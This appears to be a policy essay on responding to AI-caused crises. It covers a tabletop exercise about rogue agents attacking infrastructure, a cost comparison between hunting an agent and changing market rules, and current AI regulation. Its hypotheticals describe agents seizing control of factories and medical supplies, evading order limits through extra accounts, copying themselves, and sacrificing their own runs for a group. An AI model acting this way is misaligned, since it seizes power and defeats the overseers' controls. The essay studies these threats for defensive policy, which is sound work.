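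In the first turn, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents, whose motives are unknown, have spread through digital systems worldwide and are taking over factories.

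The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and try to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful partner |
| Uncontrolled AI | Quickly lock down networks to stop the AI spreading | Essential partner |

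These responses are incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. If the government guessed wrong in the first week, it could ruin its chances of responding well a week later. Players wanted the government to become much faster at tracing attacks that involve AI. They also wanted it to set up a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI before any crisis began.

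Some measures seemed worth taking no matter who was responsible. The players would have strengthened the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolated data centres that might be compromised, and made plans to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the AI, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They doubted the government could shut down many devices at once, and they didn't know which ones were most vulnerable. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the networks officials would use to coordinate. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

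The players also wanted to understand the motives and psychology of "a rogue AI agent" so they could communicate with it. But the scenario described many agents and did not establish that they shared a goal. If they had separate tasks, there might have been no leader to bargain with, and a deal with one agent would not have bound the others. Before analysing the agents' psychology, the players would have had to find out how many decision-makers there were.

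The exercise is evidence of what informed people would want in a crisis, not of what would work. Players also had to choose between possible attackers. They didn't face a disaster caused by ordinary systems interacting, where searching for an attacker might have wasted the first week.

### The cost of choosing the wrong model

Suppose hospitals buy medicines through AI agents supplied by twenty companies. A rumour of a shortage spreads, every agent orders early to protect its own hospital, and the orders cause a real shortage. Officials who suspect sabotage shut down the company whose agents are ordering most. Its hospitals switch to other companies' agents, which also order early. The officials have disrupted a working service and lost several days, and the shortage continues, though a temporary limit on orders could have ended it.

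Now suppose one AI agent is causing the shortage on purpose, so that hospitals will give it control of their supplies. Officials assume the cause is panic buying and limit each customer's orders. The agent keeps its orders just below the limit and places more through other accounts. The limit slows the agent down, but it still has its goal and now has more time to carry out its plan. Officials would need to find the agent, cut off its access and check whether it had left copies of itself elsewhere.

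Financial penalties have a similar weakness. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that agents deposit a bond before taking on high-stakes work and lose it if they misbehave. If the bond is $1 million and overseers catch half the misconduct, the average penalty is $500,000, so misconduct pays only if it brings in more than that. This could deter a fraudulent trading agent, or at least persuade its owner to supervise it, but it would hardly deter an agent that expected to gain control of a country's medical supplies. Some of the agents in the July attack were willing to give up their own runs for the group, so a threat to a single instance might not deter them either.

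Officials will rarely be certain which situation they are in, but they can compare the average cost of each response. The costs below are invented and are in billions of dollars.

| Response | If one agent is responsible | If the process is diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt for an agent and shut it down | 10 | 30 |
| Change the rules of the market | 100 | 10 |

If p is the chance that one agent is responsible, the average costs are

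- Hunt: 10p + 30(1 − p)
- Change the rules: 100p + 10(1 − p)

The two choices have the same expected cost when p, the probability of an agent, is 2/11, or about 18 per cent. Above that threshold, hunting for an agent is the better choice even if a diffuse process is much more likely, because overlooking a hostile agent is so expensive. If a mistaken hunt shut down systems that hospitals couldn't do without, and so cost $100 billion instead of $30 billion, the threshold would rise to 50 per cent.

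With the same figures, if p is 30 per cent, hunting costs $24 billion on average and changing the rules costs $37 billion. Officials who knew the true cause would always choose the right response and pay $10 billion. Good attribution would therefore be worth up to $14 billion, which helps explain why the players in the RAND exercise wanted it so much.

Officials could get some evidence about which model fits by shutting down a small part of the system and watching what replaced it, although a patient agent might do nothing until they stopped looking. They could also start with measures that help under either model, such as backups and isolation. Hunting for an agent while also imposing new rules on the wider system might do less harm than guessing wrong, provided that the hunt didn't disable the systems needed to enforce the rules.

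### What current rules regulate

Current rules mostly apply to particular models or to the companies that develop them. CGTN (2026) reports that the European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for high-risk systems and requires safety testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm that spreads through the businesses that use a model, which is close to the view of AI as a diffuse system. But each developer must address only the risks from its own models.

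The Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on how people use the AI. Software that ranks job applicants has to meet stricter requirements than similar software that recommends films. The EU has postponed these requirements until December 2027 at the earliest.

In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that created a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to allow for up to 30 days of government access before release. The Center for American Progress reports that the administration also applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models that month, forcing the company to withdraw them from public access. The discrete-agent view would imply this kind of direct action against particular models.

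OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord of September 2026, which puts the responsibility on companies. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the work. The companies should also ensure that their models don't hack into other systems.

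In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). But the accord is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

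| Rule or proposal | What it regulates | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | The model, through its developer | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system in a particular use | Yes, but postponed |
| US executive order, June 2026 | The model before release | No |
| US export controls, June 2026 | Named models | Yes |
| White House accord | The company and its frontier models | No |
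| MIRI's proposed agreement | The computing cluster | Not adopted |

None of these measures sets rules for how different companies' agents interact. In the medicine example, all twenty suppliers could pass their audits, because each supplier's agents did what its customers wanted. An auditor examining one company would have no reason to ask what would happen if the other nineteen did the same.

Some existing arrangements could help fill this gap. The companies that signed the accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could agree on a common way to identify agents and their owners. European regulators could compare incident reports to see whether different companies' agents had contributed to the same harm. They could also check whether one agent had caused several incidents that different companies reported as unrelated accidents.
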